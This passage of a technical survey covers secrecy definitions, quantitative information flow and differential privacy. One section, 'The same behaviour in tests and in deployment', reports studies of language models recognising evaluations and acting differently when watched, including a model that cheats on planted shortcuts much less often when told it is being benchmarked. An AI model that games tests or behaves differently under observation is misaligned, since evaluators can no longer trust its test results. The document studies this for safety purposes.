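### Clocks and memory

If agents have clocks, total secrecy is impossible, because a customer who knows that it is noon can rule out every state in which Bolt's clock shows one. Synchronous secrecy compares only points at the same time:

K_i(r, m) ∩ K_j(r′, m) ≠ ∅ for all runs r and r′ and every time m.

The three runs fail this condition. At time 0, "Acme" appears only in run 1, where Bolt hasn't paid yet, so a customer with a clock who sees "Acme" then would know that Bolt hasn't paid. The condition requires all four combinations of screen and payment to be possible at each moment. Each run supplies only one at a time, so an example needs at least four runs. For agents whose clocks are accurate only to within a few minutes, Halpern and O'Neill let the modeller specify which points an agent may rule out.

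Synchronous secrecy can also hold despite a leak if an agent forgets what it learned. Suppose a customer hears on Monday whether Bolt will pay on Tuesday, but forgets by Tuesday. Bolt's state on Monday is the same in either case, and so is the customer's state on Tuesday, so synchronous secrecy holds on both days. Yet on Monday the customer knew what Bolt was going to do. Halpern and O'Neill's run-based secrecy requires that, for every local state of i and every local state of j, some run contains both, though not necessarily at the same time. The example violates this condition because no run contains both "heard that Bolt won't pay" and "Bolt has paid".

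The two definitions agree if both agents have clocks and perfect recall, meaning that their local states preserve everything they have experienced. Halpern and O'Neill recommend proving secrecy for agents with perfect recall instead of relying on agents to forget. This also makes sense for language models, since a model that keeps no memory between conversations may still read its old notes from a file.

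### Earlier definitions as special cases

Often only part of j's state needs protection. Halpern and O'Neill specify that part with a function f of j's local state and require that i can never rule out any value of f. This is Sutherland's nondeducibility applied to the points of a system. The function also gives secrecy a direction, which nondeducibility seemed to lack. For example, a system can keep Bolt's payments secret from customers without keeping customers' questions secret from Bolt.

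Different choices of f give several definitions from the security literature, all of them forms of synchronous secrecy:

| Definition | What the low user must not learn about |
| --- | --- |
| Separability | Everything the high user has entered and seen |
| Generalized noninterference | The high user's inputs |
| Nondeducibility on strategies | The rule by which the high user chooses inputs |

McLean's separability requires that for any two traces, the system also has a trace that combines the low user's part of the first with the high user's part of the second. The match between synchronous secrecy and either separability or generalized noninterference is exact only if a trace belongs to the system whenever all its finite beginnings do. Suppose the low user may see zeros forever only if the high user enters zeros forever, but may see any finite number of zeros whatever the high user enters.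 This system fails McLean's definition because the complete infinite trace would reveal the high user's inputs, but it satisfies Halpern and O'Neill's because nobody ever sees a complete infinite trace.

The table also shows why the high user in the xor program could send a bit although the inputs stayed secret. Halpern and O'Neill attribute this to the model of the high user, whose local state recorded inputs and outputs but not what the user was trying to send. Once the local state includes the user's strategy, the ordinary definition of secrecy covers that strategy too.

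### When the posterior equals the prior

All these definitions depend only on what is possible, so the program that prints either a secret PIN or a random number satisfies them. Halpern and O'Neill describe such a leak as a change in the observer's beliefs. In their example, Bob types one of n equally likely words, and Alice's screen shows it unless a cosmic ray strikes and a random word appears instead. With 1,000 words and a 1% chance of a cosmic ray, the probability Alice assigns to Bob having typed the word she sees rises from 0.1% to about 99%.

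Probabilistic secrecy forbids such a change. At each time, and for all local states s and t that can occur then, it requires

Pr(j's state is s | i's state is t) = Pr(j's state is s).

The left side is i's posterior probability and the right side is the prior. The condition makes the two states independent, so if both agents start from the same prior, it holds in both directions or in neither.

Sometimes nobody knows the prior. For example, we may have no idea how likely a sponsor is to pay. Halpern and O'Neill then ask whether i's observations are evidence about what the others chose. They are not if

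Pr(i's state is t | D) = Pr(i's state is t | D′) for all choices D and D′ that the others could make.

A thousand heads in a row are strong evidence that a coin has two heads, but we can't calculate the probability that it does without a prior. Chong's condition on low outputs has the same form, as does Gray and Syverson's probabilistic noninterference, in which the choices are the high user's strategies.

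### Knowledge operators and named executions

Epistemic temporal logic adds an operator K_a, "agent a knows that", to linear-time temporal logic. One can write the secrecy of Bolt's payment as

G (¬K_customer paid ∧ ¬K_customer ¬paid),

which means that at every step the customer knows neither that Bolt has paid nor that it hasn't. HyperLTL has no such operator and instead names executions and compares them.

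Clarkson and colleagues (2014) argued that HyperLTL can express everything that a common epistemic temporal logic can. In *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics*, Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014) proved that under the standard semantics, neither logic can express everything the other can. They attribute the difference between the two results to an extended semantics that Clarkson and colleagues also considered, in which a quantifier over executions can serve as a quantifier over extra true-or-false labels.

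Their example of what HyperLTL can't express is that there is some moment after the start at which p is false in every execution. Suppose an operator wants a fixed time at which it can restart a payment service without interrupting anyone's payment. The epistemic formula uses an agent a that sees nothing but the clock, and F, "at some step":

F K_a ¬paying.

The agent can know that nobody is paying only if nobody is paying at that time in any execution. In HyperLTL the quantifiers come before the temporal operators, so ∀π F ¬paying(π) allows the time when nobody is paying to differ between executions. Adding quantifiers doesn't help, because any one formula can compare only a fixed number of executions.

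In the other direction, HyperLTL can express that there are two executions where p holds on the first until a step at which p fails on the second, and that the two agree about p at every later step. A knowledge operator quantifies over executions that have looked the same to an agent so far, but it can't compare two executions step by step from then on. Bozzelli and colleagues prove each claim by constructing, for every n, two systems that the example formula distinguishes but that no formula shorter than n in the other logic distinguishes.

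They also define a logic that covers both by extending HyperCTL* with past operators and with quantifiers over all executions at the same time step. "Agent a knows φ" then becomes "φ holds in every execution that has looked the same to a so far". Model checking remains decidable but can take an enormous amount of computation in the worst case, as it already could for the two older logics.

### The same behaviour in tests and in deployment

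Developers test a model before release and want it to behave the same way in tests as it does with real users. Defining secrecy by knowledge suggests requiring that the model can't know which situation it is in. Defining it by comparing executions suggests letting the model know but forbidding it to act on that knowledge.

To relate the two, let t be the task, u everything else in the model's local state when it answers, and a the answer. Neither of these formulas comes from the literature:

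ignorance: Pr(u | t, test) = Pr(u | t, deployment) for all t and u;

indifference: Pr(a | t, test) = Pr(a | t, deployment) for all t and a.

Ignorance implies indifference. The situation can affect the answer only through the model's local state, so in either situation c,

Pr(a | t, c) = Σ_u Pr(u | t, c) · Pr(a | t, u).

Under ignorance, the first factor is the same for tests and deployment, and the second doesn't depend on c, so the sums are equal. The converse fails if, for example, every test begins with a line announcing it and a coding model writes the same code with or without that line. The sums are still equal, but the model isn't ignorant, because its input shows whether it is in a test.

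The proof requires equal probabilities. Suppose a feature appears in 90% of tests and 10% of deployments, and a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 5% of cases with the feature and 40% of cases without it. The model can never be certain that it is in a test, but it takes the shortcut in 8.5% of tests and 36.5% of deployments.

Requiring that a model not know it is being tested is probably too strict for many safety tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks for which nobody yet deploys models, so the task itself may reveal the test. Halpern and O'Neill's definition is also very strict, since any difference in the agent's local state counts as knowledge, even if no model could notice it. They suggest replacing knowledge with what an agent can compute.

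Indifference is a form of noninterference in which the high input is whether anybody is testing. This makes it awkward to check by experiment. Tschantz and colleagues could set the high inputs themselves, but testers can't set this input to "deployment", because anything they run is a test. Testers have to compare their tests with records of real use.

### How often models recognise tests

Researchers can measure a model's recognition of tests by asking it whether a transcript comes from a test, counting its unprompted mentions of being tested, or looking for signs of recognition in its internal activations. Results from different methods aren't comparable.

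Models' unprompted remarks that they may be in a test have become more common. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, voiced this suspicion in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite for the later Claude Mythos Preview, internal activations indicated that the model considered it might be in a test, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings.

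*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of each of six models. At each model's best layer, the classifier ranked a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes tests from deployment, but not that the models use it. Models may recognize tests more often than any of these measurements suggest, a possibility Anthropic raises in its 2026 risk report, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

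Recognising a test doesn't by itself violate indifference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

The most direct comparison with real use is OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, November 2026), which studied six models in long tasks where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable production situations, the opposite of the usual fear that models behave well only when watched. The test and production situations were not identical, so different tasks may explain part of the gap.

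Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating the evaluation's true objective shifted success rates substantially, and stating a false objective shifted them in the opposite direction. The gaps were also largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong guess about the objective. A model's belief about a test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test.

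A small experiment from the same month found a model that did respond to such a line. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, with and without a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut without the sentence | With the sentence |
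| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 clearly violates indifference to the sentence on this task. The sentence also gives a clue to what the benchmark measures, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding about objectives. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and the comparison covers one environment. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that had exploitable flaws but no planted trap, so its low rates on planted traps poorly predict its behavior elsewhere.

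## Min-entropy leakage: measuring how much gets through

Telling the models that their task was part of a benchmark had a large effect on how often Fable 5.2 cheated and a small effect on how often Fable 5.1 did. If the measured rates were exact probabilities, both models would violate indifference, which doesn't distinguish large effects from small ones. Noninterference has the same limitation. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2011) compares a login program, which tells a visitor whether a guessed password is right, with a program that prints the password. Both violate noninterference, although the second is obviously much worse, and quantitative information flow tries to measure the difference.

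### An unreliable report of a yes/no secret

An information channel is a table that gives the probability of each output for each value of the secret. Suppose the secret is whether Bolt pays, and a program reports it truthfully with probability 0.75:

| Secret | Report "yes" | Report "no" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bolt pays | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Bolt doesn't pay | 0.25 | 0.75 |

C(x, y) is the entry in row x and column y. The prior, π(x), is how likely Bolt is to pay in the first place, which the table doesn't include.

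An observer with one guess at the secret picks the most probable value. The chance of being right before seeing any output is the prior vulnerability,

V(π) = max_x π(x).

After seeing y, the observer picks the x with the largest π(x) · C(x, y). The chance of being right, averaged over the outputs, is the posterior vulnerability,

V(π, C) = Σ_y max_x π(x) · C(x, y).

Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

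leakage = log₂ (V(π, C) / V(π)).

A leakage of one bit means seeing the output doubles the chance of a correct guess. If Bolt is as likely to pay as not, the prior vulnerability is 0.5. Each of the two reports contributes 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 to the posterior vulnerability, for a total of 0.75. The leakage is therefore log₂(0.75 / 0.5) = log₂ 1.5, or about 0.585 bits.

With other priors, the same program leaks less. If Bolt pays with probability 0.6, the leakage is log₂ (0.75 / 0.6), about 0.32 bits. If Bolt pays with probability 0.8, the leakage is zero, because "Bolt pays" is the best guess after either report. The observer still learns something, since a "no" lowers the probability that Bolt pays from 0.8 to 0.57. This case is a counterexample to a remark in *Differential Privacy* (Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, 2011) that posterior and prior uncertainty are equal only if secret and output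 are independent. For deterministic programs, Yasuoka and Terauchi prove that zero leakage is equivalent to noninterference, provided that every secret has some chance of occurring.

### Capacity, the worst case over priors

Testers seldom know the prior, so it makes sense to look for the one with the greatest leakage. This maximum is the channel's capacity, and it is easy to calculate:

capacity = log₂ Σ_y max_x C(x, y).

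In words, take the largest entry in each column, add them up and take the logarithm. Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2009), in *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks*, prove the result without the logarithm. For each output y, the product π(x) · C(x, y) is at most the largest prior probability times the largest entry in column y. Summing over the outputs gives

V(π, C) ≤ V(π) · Σ_y max_x C(x, y),

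with equality when all secrets are equally likely. For the unreliable report, the column maxima are 0.75 and 0.75, so the capacity is log₂ 1.5, the 0.585 bits already calculated.

The capacity is zero exactly when all rows of the table are the same, which is probabilistic noninterference. When it is above zero, we can use it to rank systems. In one example, the input is whether the task includes the sentence about a benchmark, and the output is whether the model takes the shortcut. For Fable 5.2, the maximum is 0.34 in the shortcut column (without the sentence) and 0.93 in the no-shortcut column (with the sentence). These add up to 1.27, so the capacity is log₂ 1.27, about 0.34 bits. For Fable 5.1, the maxima add up to 1.04, which gives about 0.06 bits. The assistant that recommends Bolt in 45% of answers when Bolt pays and 30% when Acme pays has a capacity of log₂ 1.15, about 0.2 bits.

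With two inputs, the column maxima always add up to 1 plus the total variation distance between the rows. Xu's limit on monitors is therefore a posterior vulnerability. A monitor that sees one recommendation has to guess which of two equally likely assistants made it, and it can be right at most 57.5% of the time, which is half the column maxima's sum of 1.15.

Capacity estimates from samples tend to be too high, because taking the larger entry in each column counts any chance difference as leakage. If an assistant recommends Bolt 30% of the time whoever pays, a test with 100 runs per sponsor will show about 0.07 bits on average. The 0.06 bits for Fable 5.1 may therefore be only noise.

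A single table also fits conversations poorly, because it assumes that the whole secret comes before the whole output, while a sponsor or user may react to what the system has said so far. *Formal Approaches to Information Hiding* (Alvim, 2011) shows that the simple channel is not valid for systems where secrets and outputs alternate and influence each other, and replaces it with channels that have memory and feedback.

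### Smith's case against Shannon entropy

Before 2009, most researchers measured leakage with Shannon entropy, the average uncertainty about a random variable:

H(X) = Σ_x p(x) · log₂ (1 / p(x)).

The leakage was the entropy of the secret minus its average entropy after the observer sees the output. Geoffrey Smith argued that this number can hide a serious threat. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduces his argument, which uses two programs. For a secret S that is a uniformly random 64-bit number, they are:

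```
Program A:  if S is divisible by 8 then output S, else output 1
Program B:  output the last 9 bits of S
```

Both programs are deterministic, so their Shannon leakage is just the entropy of the output. Program A prints 1 with probability 7/8. Otherwise it prints one of 2⁶¹ multiples of 8, each with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. Its Shannon leakage is

7/8 · log₂ (8/7) + 2⁶¹ · 2⁻⁶⁴ · 64 ≈ 0.17 + 8 = 8.17 bits.

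Program A prints the whole secret an eighth of the time. Program B still looks slightly worse, because it has 512 equally likely outputs and so leaks 9 bits.

Min-entropy leakage distinguishes them. In a deterministic program's table, the maximum of each output's column is 1, so if the secret is uniformly distributed, the leakage is the logarithm of the number of different outputs.

| | Program A | Program B |
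| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of outputs | 2⁶¹ + 1 | 2⁹ |
| Shannon leakage | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Min-entropy leakage | about 61 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing S after one output | about 1 in 8 | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |

Fano's inequality is the standard tool for deriving a guarantee from the Shannon figures. It turns the remaining Shannon entropy into a lower bound on the chance that a guess is wrong, but the bound barely distinguishes the two programs. It gives about 86% for Program A and 84% for Program B, while the true figures are 87.5% and almost exactly 100%. The bound can't be improved much in general, because Program A nearly reaches it. The average number of guesses an attacker needs is also a poor measure. It is about 400 times higher for Program A, because the attacker knows so little in the seven cases out of eight where the program prints 1.

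Shannon entropy also describes a real attacker, but a different one from min-entropy. It corresponds to the average number of questions of the form "is the secret in this set?" that an attacker needs to find the secret, as Alvim and colleagues explain. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* calls the debate over the two measures long-standing, while Aarhus University now describes min-entropy as the consensus definition.

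Smith also found that for deterministic programs with a uniform secret, min-entropy leakage equals the Shannon capacity, which is the maximum Shannon leakage over all priors. The two can differ for randomized programs. The unreliable report has a Shannon capacity of 0.19 bits but a min-entropy leakage of 0.585 bits. Braun and colleagues give two channels that both double the chance of guessing the secret correctly, although one has twice the Shannon capacity of the other.

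### Other things an observer may want

Min-entropy leakage assumes that the attacker gets one guess at the whole secret, but attackers can have other aims. Smith compared Program A with a third program, C, which always prints all but the last three bits of the secret. Both leak about 61 bits. An attacker who gets eight tries always succeeds against Program C. But if a wrong guess raises an alarm, Program A may be more dangerous, because the attacker knows when it has printed the secret and can refrain from guessing otherwise.

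In 2012, Mário Alvim, Smith and colleagues introduced g-leakage to cover such cases. A gain function g(w, x), with values from 0 to 1, specifies what the observer gains from action w if the secret is x. The observer chooses the action with the best expected gain, before and after seeing the output:

V_g(π) = max_w Σ_x π(x) · g(w, x);

V_g(π, C) = Σ_y max_w Σ_x π(x) · C(x, y) · g(w, x).

The g-leakage is again log₂ of the second divided by the first. Min-entropy leakage is the special case in which the actions are guesses and g is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. To model eight tries, let each action be a set of eight values. To model the alarm, add the option of not guessing, with a gain of, say, 0.5. The two programs then compare as follows:

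| Attacker | Program A | Program C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One try | 61 bits | 61 bits |
| Eight tries | 58 bits | 61 bits |
| One try, or 0.5 for not guessing | 0.17 bits | 0 bits |

Capacity is an upper bound on all of these figures, and on g-leakage in general, for any prior and any gain function without negative values. This is because replacing each C(x, y) by the largest entry in its column can only increase V_g(π, C), and the result is V_g(π) times the sum of the column maxima. Seeing the unreliable report therefore multiplies an observer's expected gain by at most 1.5 for any such gain function.

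### Processing an output further

Suppose another program receives the unreliable report and flips it with probability 0.1. The result is truthful with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and the capacity falls to log₂ 1.4, about 0.49 bits. Processing an output never increases its leakage, for any prior or gain function, because an observer who sees the original output could run the same processing themselves.

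This gives a way to compare channels without choosing a gain function. Channel D refines channel C if D is C followed by further processing. (This is a different sense of "refine" from removing behaviours that a specification allows.) David Blackwell proved the converse for statistical experiments in the early 1950s. His theorem implies that if D never gives an observer a higher expected gain than C, under any prior and any gain function, then D refines C. Many pairs of channels remain unranked, including programs A and C, since each is worse for one of the attackers in the table.

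The result holds only if the later step has no other access to the secret. An editor who shortens the assistant's answers without knowing who pays can't add to the sponsor's influence, but one who also takes Bolt's money can. Smith (2011) surveys the theory of such cascades, in which one channel feeds the next. Channels joined in other ways can leak more together than either does alone.

For deterministic programs C and D, D refines C if any two secrets that give the same output in C also give the same output in D. Two secrets are enough to show a violation, and Yasuoka and Terauchi classify the comparison of two programs under all priors as a 2-safety problem.

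### Checking a limit on leakage

Checking a nonzero limit on leaked bits takes more executions than checking noninterference. For a deterministic program with a uniform secret and no other inputs, "at most log₂ k bits leak" means, as in the HyperLTL version, that no k + 1 secrets produce k + 1 different outputs. Yasuoka and Terauchi prove that this is a (k + 1)-safety property and that fewer than k + 1 traces are not always enough to show a violation. When k = 1, the limit is zero bits and the property is noninterference, which takes two traces to check.

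A verifier can check the limit by self-composition with k + 1 copies of the program, asserting at the end that at least two of the outputs are equal. Checking that the login program leaks at most one bit takes three copies. The program has only two possible outputs, so at least two of the three copies must agree, and the assertion holds. A limit of 9 bits takes 513 copies, and Yasuoka and Terauchi doubt that the method will be practical.

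No fixed number of copies is enough to check a limit on Shannon leakage. Suppose a program prints a different secret in each of four executions. A larger program could have those four executions and a million others that all print the same thing, so its average leakage would be almost zero. The four executions therefore prove that there are at least four outputs, but nothing about the average. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2012) accordingly classifies an upper limit on Shannon leakage as hyperliveness and one on min-entropy leakage as hypersafety.

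The same dilution can occur when a program also has low inputs, such as the customer's budget. If the limit applies to an average over budgets, many harmless budgets can mask a leak at one budget, and the limit is no longer k-safety for any k. A limit on capacity avoids this because it applies to the worst budget.

Counting outputs is not enough for randomized programs. A verifier needs the output probabilities or a guarantee that bounds them. Differential privacy is one such guarantee, and Alvim and colleagues prove that it limits min-entropy leakage.

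### What a number of bits leaves out

Min-entropy leakage doesn't show which bits get out. Suppose a salary is a 16-bit number of euros, with all values equally likely. A program that prints the first nine bits leaks nine bits, and so does one that prints the last nine. But the first program reveals the salary to within 128 euros, while the second reveals only the remainder after division by 512, which is of little use to a colleague who wants to know roughly what someone earns.

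Min-entropy leakage also doesn't show how likely the observer is to succeed, because it measures a ratio. A login attempt against a random 64-bit password leaks one bit, which raises the chance of guessing the password from 2⁻⁶⁴ to 2⁻⁶³. A perfectly reliable report of whether Bolt pays also leaks one bit if both answers are equally likely beforehand, but it raises the chance of guessing correctly from 0.5 to 1. Braun and colleagues propose a second measure, additive leakage, which subtracts the prior vulnerability from the posterior one. It is 0.5 for the reliable report and practically zero for the login attempt.

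Averaging over outputs can hide a bad case. Smith's example is an election in which each voter chooses one of two candidates at random. With six voters, publishing the tally raises the chance of guessing all six votes from 1/64 to 7/64, a leakage of 2.8 bits. But a tally of six to nothing reveals every vote.

The harm depends on what people do with the output. In the integrity reading, one bit of influence from a web page may determine the colour of a laptop or whether an agent empties a bank account, and a one-bit limit allows both. A gain function can give the second outcome more weight, but someone has to choose the weights. For a shutdown order, however, high capacity is desirable, since low capacity would mean that the order makes little difference.

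## Differential privacy as quantitative noninterference

A company that publishes its average salary can reveal one person's pay. If ten employees earn 4,000 euros a month on average, and the average rises to 4,100 when an eleventh joins, the newcomer earns 11 × 4,100 − 10 × 4,000 = 5,100 euros. Noninterference would prevent this only by forbidding the company to publish the average.

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't learn without it. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow*, compare this condition to noninterference, since both forbid any leakage and both proved too strong for practical use. Cynthia Dwork showed that no useful database can satisfy Dalenius's condition, because of what readers may already know. Alvim,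 Andrés and colleagues (2015), in *On the information leakage of differentially-private mechanisms*, give the example of a reader who knows that a certain person earns exactly the average of the salaries in a database. Publishing the average then reveals that person's salary to the reader, even if the person isn't in the database. More generally, anything new that a publication teaches its readers could reveal a fact about a particular person to someone with the right side information.

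Dwork proposed differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the output. Google, Apple and Microsoft adopted it early, and the US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census (Bailie and Gong, 2023, *Differential Privacy: General Inferential Limits via Intervals of Measures*).

### Two databases that differ in one record

Two databases are adjacent if they differ in exactly one person's record. (Some versions count adding or removing a record instead.) A randomized program M satisfies ε-differential privacy if

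Pr(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(x′) ∈ S) for all adjacent databases x and x′ and every set S of outputs.

Adjacency is symmetric, so neither probability can exceed the other by more than a factor of e^ε. For ε = 0.1, this factor is about 1.105. Like noninterference, the definition compares two executions whose inputs differ in a specified way, but it allows their output distributions to differ a little.

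The unreliable report of whether Bolt pays, which is truthful with probability 0.75, satisfies the definition if we treat the secret as a database with one record. Each report is at most 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 times as likely under one secret as under the other, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Statisticians call this method randomized response. To achieve a given ε, the program flips the true answer with probability 1/(e^ε + 1).

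For counts, the usual method is to add random noise z with a density proportional to e^(−ε|z|). Changing one record changes the true count by at most 1, and therefore changes the density at any published number by a factor of at most e^ε. For ε = 0.1, the average magnitude of the noise is about 10. Noise of that size hardly matters for a count in the thousands but makes a count of 3 useless.

### Zero ε and distant inputs

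If ε = 0, adjacent databases must have the same output distribution. If one can also get from any database to any other by changing one record at a time, then all databases have the same output distribution, which is probabilistic noninterference.

This conclusion fails if the graph isn't connected. For example, if adjacent databases always have the same number of records, no chain of changes leads from a database with ten records to one with eleven. A program that prints the exact number of records therefore satisfies the definition with ε = 0, and Bailie and Gong point out that differential privacy doesn't hide this number.

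A modeller can also leave such gaps on purpose. For the laptop assistant, we could call two inputs adjacent if they have the same budget and different sponsors (this application isn't from the literature). With ε = 0, the sponsor then has no effect on the answer at any budget, while the budget may affect it freely. The adjacency relation plays the same role here as the condition "equal low inputs" in noninterference.

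For ε above zero, the guarantee weakens as two databases differ in more records. If they differ in d records, a chain of d single-record changes connects them. Each change can multiply the probability of an output by at most e^ε, so the total factor is at most e^(εd). With ε = 0.1, this bound is about 1.105 for one record, 2.7 for ten and 22,000 for a hundred. Some weakening is necessary, since a statistic that barely changed when everybody's records changed would be useless.

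### From ε to bits

These factors also limit min-entropy leakage. In 2011, Alvim and colleagues proved that an ε-differentially private program leaks at most

u · log₂ (v · e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε)) bits

about a database of u people, each with one of v possible values. One of the values can be "absent". The limit holds for every prior.

| People (u) | Values each (v) | ε | Limit on leakage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
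| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.55 bits |
| 1 | 2 | ln 3 | 0.585 bits |
| 100 | 2 | 0.1 | 7.03 bits |
| 100 | 2 | 5 | 99.03 bits |

The unreliable report has a capacity of 0.585 bits, exactly the limit in the second row. In the third row, an output can multiply the chance of guessing all 100 values by about 130, but this raises it only from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to about 2⁻⁹³. In the last row, an observer could guess the whole database correctly more than half the time. So if ε is large, a program can satisfy the definition and protect almost nothing.

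Most people care more about their own record than about the whole database. If an observer already knows everybody else's values, the same formula with u = 1 bounds the leakage about the remaining person, however large the database is. With two possible values and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.07 bits, enough to raise the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 52.5%.

### Why symmetry gives the limit

The proof works on the program's channel table, which has a row for each of the vᵘ possible databases and a column for each output. Capacity is the logarithm of the sum of the column maxima, so the aim is to limit this sum. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, first turn the table into a more regular one with the same sum:

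- If several columns have their maximum in the same row, add them together. Then arrange the columns so that each maximum lies on the diagonal. Each column now belongs to one database.
- Relabel the people and their values in every way that keeps adjacent databases adjacent, and average the resulting tables. Some relabelling takes any database to any other, so all diagonal entries become equal. Call this common value m.

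Neither step breaks differential privacy, because sums and averages of numbers that satisfy the inequality also satisfy it.

Now take any row. The entry in the column of a database d changes away must be at least m / e^(εd), because that column contains m at its own database. There are C(u, d) ways to choose which d people to change, and v − 1 new values for each of them. The entries of a row add up to 1, so

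1 ≥ m · Σ_d C(u, d) · (v − 1)^d · e^(−εd) = m · (1 + (v − 1) · e^(−ε))ᵘ.

The last step uses the binomial theorem. Solving for m gives m ≤ (e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε))ᵘ. The sum of the column maxima is vᵘ · m, and taking its logarithm gives the bound in the theorem.

For one person, two values and e^ε = 3, the inequality is m + m/3 ≤ 1, so m is at most 0.75. When both answers to a yes/no secret are equally likely, no program with this ε can report the secret correctly more than 75% of the time. For more people with two values each, applying randomized response to every record separately reaches the limit, so no tighter bound holds in general.

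A program with few outputs may have a lower limit. Alvim and colleagues show that with r possible outputs, and ℓ for log_v r rounded down, the leakage is at most

log₂ (r · e^(εu) / ((v − 1 + e^ε)^ℓ − e^(εℓ) + e^(εu))).

For ten people with two values each, ε = 0.1 and a yes/no output, this bound is 0.55 bits, compared with 0.70 from the general theorem. With four outputs it rises to 0.87 bits, so the general theorem then gives the tighter bound.

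Barthe and Köpf (2011) independently studied the same question using coding theory. They built differentially private channels whose leakage grows with the number of possible inputs, so no bound on leakage can depend on ε alone. They also showed that finding the best bounds of a certain algebraic form is decidable.

They give a simpler limit, ε · u · log₂ e, for databases with two values per person. Any two databases are at most u changes apart, so each column's maximum is at most e^(εu) times the entry in any fixed row. That row adds up to 1, so the column maxima add up to at most e^(εu), and taking log₂ gives the limit. For 100 people and ε = 0.1, this is 14.4 bits, about twice the exact figure.

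The simple argument needs no symmetry. Edwards, Rubinstein and colleagues (2020), in *A Graph Symmetrisation Bound on Channel Information Leakage under Blowfish Privacy*, extend the limit to any adjacency graph. If the graph falls into separate components, and dₜ is the greatest distance within component t, the leakage is at most

log₂ Σₜ e^(ε · dₜ).

With ε = 0, this is the logarithm of the number of components. An observer may learn only which component the input belongs to, for example by learning the number of records or the customer's budget.

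### A tiny leak with no finite ε

A low leakage doesn't guarantee differential privacy. Suppose a program holds one secret bit, prints it one time in a hundred, and otherwise prints "nothing":

| Secret | Prints 0 | Prints 1 | Prints "nothing" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The column maxima add up to 1.01, so the capacity is log₂ 1.01, about 0.014 bits. But the program prints 0 with probability 0.01 under one secret and never under the other. No finite factor e^ε can raise a probability of zero to 0.01, so the program doesn't satisfy the definition for any ε.

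Randomized response with ε = 0.02 has the same capacity. It tells the truth 50.5% of the time, so nobody can be sure of the true answer from its output. The program in the table usually reveals nothing but occasionally reveals the whole secret. Alvim and colleagues suggest that an average such as min-entropy leakage may suit companies, which can spread the cost of occasional incidents, while the worst case matters more to the person whose secret is leaked.

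A worst-case definition can also be too strict. Suppose a program prints a random four-digit number other than the secret PIN. Its capacity is about 0.00014 bits, and an observer learns only that one of 10,000 candidates is wrong. Yet the program violates differential privacy for every ε, because the printed number has probability zero under exactly one secret. Alvim and colleagues use a channel of this kind to show that even a capacity close to zero does not bound ε.

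Many practitioners use a relaxed version with a second number, δ:

Pr(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ.

The program that prints its secret one time in a hundred satisfies the relaxed definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. If it did this to each record in a database of 10,000, it would publish about 100 of them, so δ has to be very small for the definition to mean much. The bound on δ also has to be proved, because a tester who runs a program 10,000 times will probably never see an output that occurs once in a million runs, even if that output reveals the whole secret.

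### Proving privacy with two linked runs

Verifiers can prove noninterference by putting two copies of a program side by side and asserting that their outputs agree. For differential privacy they must also handle random noise, which they do in two main ways.

One way to check that a program is differentially private is to track sensitivity, the most that changing one record can change a result. The number of employees earning more than 5,000 euros has sensitivity 1, and three times that number has sensitivity 3. The total payroll has no finite sensitivity unless the program caps each salary. With a cap of 10,000 euros, its sensitivity is 10,000. In 2010, Jason Reed and Benjamin Pierce introduced a programming language whose types record sensitivity. Its type checker works out the sensitivity of a calculation from its parts, then confirms that the program adds enough noise, in proportion to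 sensitivity divided by ε.

The other way is a coupling, which links the random choices of the two runs. Gilles Barthe and colleagues developed program logics for such proofs. Here is a coupling for a noisy count, with noise of density proportional to e^(−ε|z|):

```
first run             second run
c := count(db)        c' := count(db')        c and c' differ by at most 1
draw noise z          use z' = z + c - c'     costs at most ε
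output c + z          output c' + z'          equal
```

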